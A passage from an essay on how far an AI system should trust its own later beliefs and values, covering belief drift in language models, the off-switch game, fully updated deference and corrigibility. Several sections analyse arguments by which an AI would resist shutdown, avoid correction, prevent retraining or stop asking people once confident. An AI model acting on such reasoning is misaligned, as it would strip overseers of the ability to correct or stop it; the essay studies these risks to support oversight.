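Later beliefs can also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. Developers may retrain an AI system, someone may talk it into a view, or it may drift over a long conversation. Christensen's flying drug is an extreme example, but the cases that matter for an AI system are usually less obvious, because the same event can both inform the system and distort its judgment. Retraining on a new survey teaches the system something, but retraining it to sound more decisive may raise its confidence without giving it new evidence.

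One way to distinguish learning from other changes is to ask whether the later belief depends on the truth. Suppose a system is 60% confident that residents want the policy and may end up at 95%. If it is just as likely to reach 95% whether or not they want it, then reaching 95% is no evidence, and on that supposition its credence should still be 60%. Now suppose it has a 90% chance of reaching 95% if residents want the policy and a 30% chance if they don't. On the supposition that it reaches 95%, its present credence should be

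(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

In Briggs's version of Reflection, the correction for distortion would be 13 percentage points. The system could accept the full 95% only if its chance of becoming that confident when residents don't want the policy were about 7%.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far ordinary activities change what models say and do. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context (the text it can currently see), and then asked the question again. They used two groups of tasks:

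- In debate and persuasion, two models discussed a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe to answer. In debates, both argued for their own side. In persuasion, one tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds, using a set technique such as giving facts or encouraging empathy. There were 30 dilemmas and 30 requests, and the researchers ran each three times.
- In reading and research, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or gathered material from the web with a research tool. The researchers then compared its answers to 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control with the answers it had given before.

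The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The persuasion column is for the technique of giving facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
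| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

A change of mind after a debate isn't necessarily a fault, since the other side may have had better arguments. Some changes may also be random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The results for reading are more worrying. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs consistently moved towards the politics of the text they read, so anyone who knew which text a model was about to read could predict which way it would move. A model with the martingale property wouldn't shift predictably if someone assigned the text without regard to which side was right.

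To test whether the models were responding to relevant content, the researchers repeated part of the reading experiment with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. For each survey topic, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest to it in meaning. The shifts didn't consistently shrink. With 200 sentences blanked out, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers on this smaller set of questions after reading conservative texts, and 53% after progressive ones. If a book changes a model's view on gun control without the passages about gun control, the model is probably responding to the book's general outlook. This isn't conclusive, because similarity of meaning is a crude guide to relevance, and a passage about something else could still contain a good argument.

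The models also did tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. These choices often changed when the stated beliefs did, but not always by the same amount. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 40% of its choices and 24.9% of its stated beliefs. After research, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its choices and 1.7% of its stated beliefs. Under persuasion, stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A system that monitored only its own stated beliefs could miss some changes in how it acts.

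All six models date from 2025. The researchers tested them immediately after each task, so it isn't clear how long the shifts last. But even a temporary shift matters if the system makes its decision at the end of a long conversation.

A system can also change the people it is studying. Suppose 55% of residents favour a policy today. The system publishes persuasive material about it, and a month later 80% are in favour. An unbiased survey may then make the system rightly confident that residents now want the policy, but the survey is weak evidence of what they wanted before. It is evidence of what they would want after reflection only if the material resembled what they would have learned by reflecting.

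### Deferring to later desires

So far the later self has had different beliefs about what people value. People's values can change too, as can a system's own preferences. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, considers a principle for desires that parallels the martingale property. If Des₁(X) is how desirable you now find X, and Des₂(X) is how desirable you will find it later, then Desire Reflection requires

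Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

where E₁ is your present expectation. This doesn't forbid changes of taste. In Arntzenius's example, you may like bananas more than oranges today and know that you will like oranges more tomorrow. The principle is only violated if you now want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for it.

The argument for the principle resembles the betting argument against Ann. Suppose you usually order orange juice for breakfast, but today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow instead. You know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to switch back. The seller can collect 20 cents and bring you the orange juice you would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and refuse the first switch, but he still finds the predictable reversal deeply worrying.

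His own argument needs only the weaker principle that learning new evidence and conditioning on it shouldn't by itself produce a violation. He compares your later self to a friend who started with your beliefs and desires and has since learned more. If the friend can't pass on the information but can tell you what to do, you should take the advice.

Schwarz objects to the equation with a lottery example. Mary can buy a ticket for $1 that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, she still has a tiny chance of winning because of an administrative error. She should obviously buy it. Later, she learns whether she won but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would then be a dollar better off. So buying the ticket is right even though she can be certain in advance that she will later hope she didn't.

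Schwarz instead accepts a conditional version, at least when desires change only in response to evidence: on the supposition that you will later find X desirable to degree x, you should find it desirable to degree x now. Mary satisfies this because not buying can be worth $1,000 to her later only if she has won, and winning without buying a ticket is worth $1,000 to her now.

Much of the disagreement comes from how Schwarz's example measures desirability. Mary's later hopes depend on how good it would be to *find out* that she hadn't bought a ticket, given that she won. If she asks instead what not buying would have *caused*, the puzzle goes away. Having won, she can be almost sure that she bought a ticket and would have won nothing without it, so she should be glad she bought it. Arntzenius similarly concludes from another case that evidential decision theory, which rates actions by how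 good the news of having done them would be, violates his weaker principle, while causal decision theory, which rates them by their effects, can satisfy it.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on how we measure desirability. She gives counterexamples to the principle that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things, you should have that preference now. In one, a fourteen-year-old is considering having a child. If she has one, she will love the child and reasonably prefer that it exists, but she should still prefer now to wait until she is older.

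According to Harman, beliefs differ from preferences because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, while what someone can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, which changes. The girl's later preference will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, but she doesn't have that reason now because she doesn't love that child yet. If she waits, she will probably love a different child and be glad she waited. The reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" works only when being glad is a sign that the choice was the best one, as in Harman's example of staying in to work on a paper instead of going to a film.

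The same problem arises for a system that judges policies by predicting whether people will later approve of them. Suppose 90% of residents would come to like a car-free street because they made friends in its new cafés, and 90% would come to like a street with more parking because they opened businesses that relied on it. The system could be very confident that residents would later approve of either policy, but that would give it no reason to choose one over the other. Later approval is better evidence if it comes from facts that residents could in principle have learned beforehand, such as how noisy the street would be.

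This also limits how far one can treat values as estimates. If a person's preference is an estimate of something fixed, a better-informed later preference deserves the same deference as a better-informed belief. But a preference that is partly an attachment to particular people and places can reasonably change without becoming more accurate.

### When to defer now

A system defers to its later view by moving its present credence towards the credence it expects to hold later. This makes sense only if both credences concern the same claim, with the same date, group of people and process of reflection. The later credence must also be better informed. Two reasonable people can weigh the same comments differently, and if a system expects to drift from one person's view to the other's without learning or reasoning further, it has no reason to adopt the second view now.

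The system also needs to estimate how often it would become confident if the claim were false. It can do this using past cases where the answer later became known. Suppose it studied the comments on 200 earlier policies, and the cities then held votes on them. It could calculate the share of rejected policies for which it had become 95% sure of approval. In the example above, a share of 7% would justify 95% confidence in the claim, supposing the system later becomes 95% sure, while a share of 30% would justify only 82%.

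Some further checks don't need known answers. The system can repeat the study from the same starting point, but with the comments in a different order or after reading unrelated political texts. If its conclusion changes, part of its later confidence comes from something other than what the comments say. It can also check whether its favoured hypothesis would have predicted the answers it received. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the later belief is right, because every run could share the same mistake.

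If the question is about present attitudes, the system can check its conclusions against what people say. If it is about what they would want after long reflection, only partial checks are available, such as the views of residents who spent a weekend discussing the policy with experts. If a system has predicted the results of weekend discussions well, its predictions about slightly longer ones deserve some trust. It has much less reason to defer to its later opinion about what people would conclude after years of thought, because nobody has been able to tell it when such opinions were wrong.

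## How should expected certainty about values affect what an AI does now?

A system that is unsure whether people want something done can go ahead, drop the idea, study the question further or ask someone. The more certain it expects to become through study, the less it expects to gain from asking. Its forecast of its own certainty therefore affects how willing it is to let people correct it.

### Letting a person decide

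Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. U may be negative, and the robot is uncertain about it. It has three options:

- act at once, in a way that stops the person from intervening
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

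Write π(U) for the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational person who knows U blocks the action exactly when U is negative. The gain is then

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

If the robot waits instead of switching itself off, it gains the value of the good actions that the person allows. If it waits instead of acting, it avoids the losses that the person prevents. Δ is the smaller of these two gains because the robot compares waiting with its best alternative.

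Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This is Good's result about free evidence, with the person's decision as the evidence. The result requires that the robot care about what the person values and that the person's decision reflect U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting could never be better than the best alternative.

### Asking or studying

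Suppose an action is worth 10 if people would approve of it and −20 if they wouldn't, and a system is 60% confident that they would. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping is worth 0. If the system first asks someone who reliably knows the answer, it will act only when people approve, so the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The system could also study the question. As in the earlier example, it expects a 61% chance of ending at 95% and a 39% chance of ending at 5%. At 95%, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5. At 5%, it should stop. Studying is therefore worth about 0.61 × 8.5, or 5.2, if the study loses no value. If asking the person loses more than about 0.8 in value, the system should prefer its own later judgment to the person's.

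This calculation assumes that the 95% verdicts will be right 95% of the time. If they turn up just as often but are right only 80% of the time, acting on one is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and studying is worth only 2.4.

| How often "95%" verdicts are right | Value of studying | Most that asking could cost and still be better |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
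| 70% | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 67% | 0 | 6.0 |

An overconfident forecast of future certainty therefore makes a system undervalue asking. If asking lowers the payoff by 2, a system that trusts its forecast of 95% certainty will study and get 2.4 on average, when it could have asked and got 4. If the verdicts are right less than two thirds of the time, studying is worse than stopping, because it leads the system to act when it shouldn't.

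The same error affects what the system does after studying. If it is 95% confident in its verdict, it thinks a reliable answer would be worth only 1, because it sees a 5% chance that the answer would prevent a loss of 20. If the verdict actually has an 80% chance of being right, the answer would be worth 4.

### When people make mistakes

Real people sometimes allow bad actions and block good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

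Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions track U closely, but not when the robot is fairly sure and the person often overrules it for no good reason. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

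In the payoff example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether or not people would approve. When the system is 60% confident that people would approve, asking is better than stopping if the person errs less than 43% of the time. When it is 95% confident, it will ask rather than act only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. But if it is right only 80% of the time when it is 95% confident, it should ask anyone who errs less than a third of the time. The overconfident system would therefore ignore people with error rates between about 9.5% and a third, even though asking them would improve its decisions.

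*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if the person is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But making a system as uncertain as possible can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what its evidence supported. With more uncertainty than that, it waited more readily but achieved less.

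A rational person can also lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that when the AI knows things the person doesn't, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the AI to avoid shutdown, even though both want the same outcome. For instance, the AI might know that a car park is about to close, which makes a parking policy better than the person thinks. Garber and colleagues also find that allowing limited communication between the two can make the AI defer less often.

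### The value of moral information

Sometimes nobody can give a reliable answer because people are unsure what is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how much someone in this position should spend on finding out. They define moral information as anything that should change one's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments and experiences. They value it as decision analysts value empirical information, by how much it improves the expected result of one's decision.

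In the main example, the head of a foundation is choosing where to donate $10 million. A malaria charity would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy life. Campaigns for cage-free eggs would be worth the equivalent of 3.8 million such years if the conditions of hens matter to a certain degree, but she gives that a credence of 1%. The campaigns are therefore worth 38,000 years in expectation, so she should choose the malaria charity.

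If she could learn the truth for certain, she would have a 1% chance of switching and gaining the equivalent of 3.7 million years. That chance is worth 37,000 years in expectation, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's rate of $100 for each year. But she can only read the philosophical literature, and its majority opinion may be wrong.

| How often the majority opinion is right | Her credence that hens matter, if the majority thinks so | Value of investigating |
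|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | 0 |

If the investigation's conclusions are less than about 73% reliable, it is worthless for this decision, because neither answer would make her change the grant. As in the payoff example, the value of studying depends heavily on how reliable the conclusions will be.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest using past changes of mind to estimate how much further study would change one's view. Someone could count the months they have spent on ethical research and the times they changed their mind, and note how much each change affected their decisions. People who haven't done such research could use other people's records.

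Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may be evidence of overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues agree that people probably often react too strongly to new moral considerations, but point out that self-interest and conformity also make people too reluctant to change their views. Both points suggest that counting changes isn't enough. MacAskill and colleagues say that only justified changes should count, but the record they describe doesn't show which were justified.

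### Fully updated deference

If a system defers to people only because it is uncertain about their values, it will have less reason to defer as it learns what they value. In the payoff example, the gain from asking a reliable person falls from 6 when the system is 60% confident to 1 at 95% and 0.02 at 99.9%. At 99.9%, the system will overrule anyone who errs more than about once in 500 decisions.

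Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described this difficulty in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the website Arbital. He argued that an AI might not accept being shut down even if it is unsure what its goal should be and believes that people know better, because it may do better by first learning what it can from people and then pursuing the goal itself.

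For example, an AI might have three theories of what people want and consider them equally likely. It can achieve a value of 10 by pursuing the right theory and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. If it shuts down, people will achieve a value of 6 on their own, whichever theory is right.

| Option | Expected value by the AI's own estimate |
|---|---|
| Guess a theory now | 3.3 |
| Shut down | 6 |
| Stay on, learn which theory is right, then pursue it | 10 |

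The AI would shut down if it had only the first two options, but with all three available it would rather stay on. The prospect of learning gives it a reason to resist being shut down today, even if it hasn't learned anything yet. A forecast of future certainty matters most here, because an AI that expects to be nearly certain of people's values next year has a reason to make sure it is still running then.

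Self-trust strengthens an AI's reason to avoid shutdown. A system with Total Trust in its later self would let that self make every decision, so it would see shutdown as the loss of a good decision-maker.

Making people's values impossible to learn would give an AI no reason to think that people would pursue the right goal after shutting it down, because nothing they did would reveal what they value. The AI would also eventually conclude that it had learned all it could, and would then maximise the average of its remaining theories of what people value, much like an AI with a fixed goal. Yudkowsky adds that an AI would resist changes to the rule by which it learns values, for the same reason that an AI with a fixed goal would resist changes to that goal.

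He thinks the AI would have to believe that its conclusions will still be wrong after it has considered every piece of evidence, including the fact that people are trying to shut it down. This seems hard to build in, because a system that knew of a flaw in its reasoning would normally correct for it. For example, if it knew that conclusions it held with 95% confidence were right only 80% of the time, it would lower its confidence to 80% and carry on. It would then ask more often, but it wouldn't defer permanently.

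### Replies

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-designed the off-switch game. Russell's research centre at Berkeley develops assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximise what a person values but must infer those values from the person's behaviour.

Russell replied that the off-switch argument also applies to staying on and learning. Continuing to observe is an action, and people may object to it, for example because it uses scarce resources. Unless the AI is certain that observing is harmless, it should announce this plan too and let people decide. He also thought the objection assumes an AI that is certain of something badly wrong, which could happen only if its designers initially gave the truth a probability of zero. If the AI's final view of people's values was only slightly wrong, people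 would probably still be far better off than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop listening before it is certain. It stops when it expects to lose more than it gains by collecting further evidence, and by then its best estimate of human values may still be far from the truth. He agreed that a rule for learning values would be much simpler than a complete description of them, but said nobody had found a rule that works.

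Both arguments hold under their own assumptions. If the person is rational and knows U, and consulting them has no drawback, Δ never falls below zero, so even an AI that is certain about U gains nothing by disabling its off switch. But if asking has a drawback or the person makes mistakes, a sufficiently confident AI will prefer to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, use that source and then decide.

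The danger depends on whether the AI's confidence is justified. If its model of human values is good, people lose little when it stops deferring. If the model is wrong in a way that further evidence won't correct, people need to be able to stop the AI, but it is no longer uncertain enough to have a reason to let them. The post similarly concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that can't be corrected.

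*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error could have this effect. In one game, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to people, and a safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It takes the risky action regardless of what people advise or what it learns from them. People then lose 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the average they can gain from the other games.

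Telling the faulty system to shut down doesn't help, because it assigns shutting down a value of 0 and continuing a higher value. Carey then considers a system hard-coded to obey the shutdown instruction. People can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it takes the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid the point where people can give the instruction if it can find a way.

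Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. First, it might not value learning. Good's theorem assumes that the reasoner updates by conditioning, for example, and an AI may not do this. Second, it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences.

Some researchers would rather not rely on uncertainty about goals. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a few separate goals, ranked by priority, to guarantee that an AI accepts correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between shorter and longer lives, which also wouldn't require this uncertainty. There has been progress on assistance games too. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first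 scalable method for solving them, which worked in a Minecraft environment with more than 10^400 possible goals. This is evidence that AIs can infer goals from a very large known set, but the dispute is mainly about what happens when the right goal isn't in the set.

### Binding a later self

A system that doubts its later judgment can discount that judgment or restrict what its later self is able to do. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other, given the opportunity. The two agents can be the same system at different times. Under this definition, a system that doesn't trust its later self would choose to change it in some way, given the opportunity.

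In the payoff example, suppose nobody is available to ask until the study is over, and asking then will reduce the payoff by 2. The present system knows that its later "95%" verdicts will be right only 80% of the time, but its later self will believe the 95% figure. The later self will think asking is worth 1 at most, so it won't ask, and the study will be worth 2.4. If the present system could require its later self to ask before acting, whatever the verdict, the value would rise to 6 − 2 = 4.

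Demski and colleagues study when an agent would have no wish to modify itself. Their main result is about an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. The agent knows that its decision rule will determine its later actions, but not what those actions will be. Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

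They call their results sketches, and some of their assumptions are strong. One is that the agent's estimate of how well its rule will choose is at least as high as its estimate for the best choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. Another is that a modification can change what the agent does in only one situation.

They leave the case of a bounded reasoner open. For instance, commitments based on a logical inductor's arbitrary early beliefs could be very bad. A reasoner that commits too early might prevent its better-informed later self from correcting earlier mistakes.

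A system's distrust of its later self can also make it less safe. If it expects developers to retrain it with values it now considers wrong, it has a reason to prevent the retraining, just as it would to restrict an overconfident later self. Demski and colleagues include this case in their framework, where accepting correction means the AI trusts people enough not to interfere with them. It therefore seems better for developers to choose the restrictions and put them where the system can't change them. Carey's hard-coded shutdown is one such restriction, though it works only if the system can't avoid it.

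### What developers could record

A developer can't tell from a system's confidence whether its 95% verdicts are right 95% or 80% of the time. It could find out by requiring the system to record its forecasts and then checking them. Before each study, the system would record:

- the exact claim, including its date and whose views it concerns
- its present credence
- its forecast of its later credence, as a probability distribution
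- how often it expects its later verdicts to be right, at each level of confidence

Afterwards, the developer would add the credence the system actually reached, and the correct answer once it is known. The system shouldn't be able to edit earlier entries.

A system's forecasts of its future confidence and accuracy should be scored separately, because it can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose it makes the 95%-or-5% forecast for 100 policies that each start at 60%. It ends at 95% for 61 of them and at 5% for 39, as it predicted. But residents approve of only 49 of the 61 policies, and of 11 of the 39. The system forecast its confidence almost perfectly, but its average squared error fell only from 0.24 to about 0.21, not to the 0.05 it expected.

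The developer could then use the measured accuracy to decide when the system should ask. In the payoff example, the system would value studying at 2.4 instead of 5.2, and would ask whenever asking meant giving up less than 3.6 in payoff.

With 61 verdicts, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 95%. A system correctly calibrated at 95% confidence would still get two or more wrong about 9% of the time if it were tested on only ten verdicts.

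If the developer asks people only about the policies the system recommends, it won't discover good policies that the system wrongly rejected. It could avoid this by asking about a random sample of all the policies, including those the system was sure about. This would take effort even when the system was right, but it would show whether the system's accuracy was changing.

If a system were scored only on how well it forecasts its own confidence, it would also be rewarded for never changing its mind, or for predicting that it will reach 95% confidence and then ending its inquiry once it finds enough favourable arguments. Scoring the accuracy of its verdicts would penalise both strategies if the verdicts were wrong.

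For some questions, such as what residents would want after years of reflection, the developer will never get a correct answer to add to the record. The developer could require the system to get people's permission before acting on those questions, however confident it becomes.
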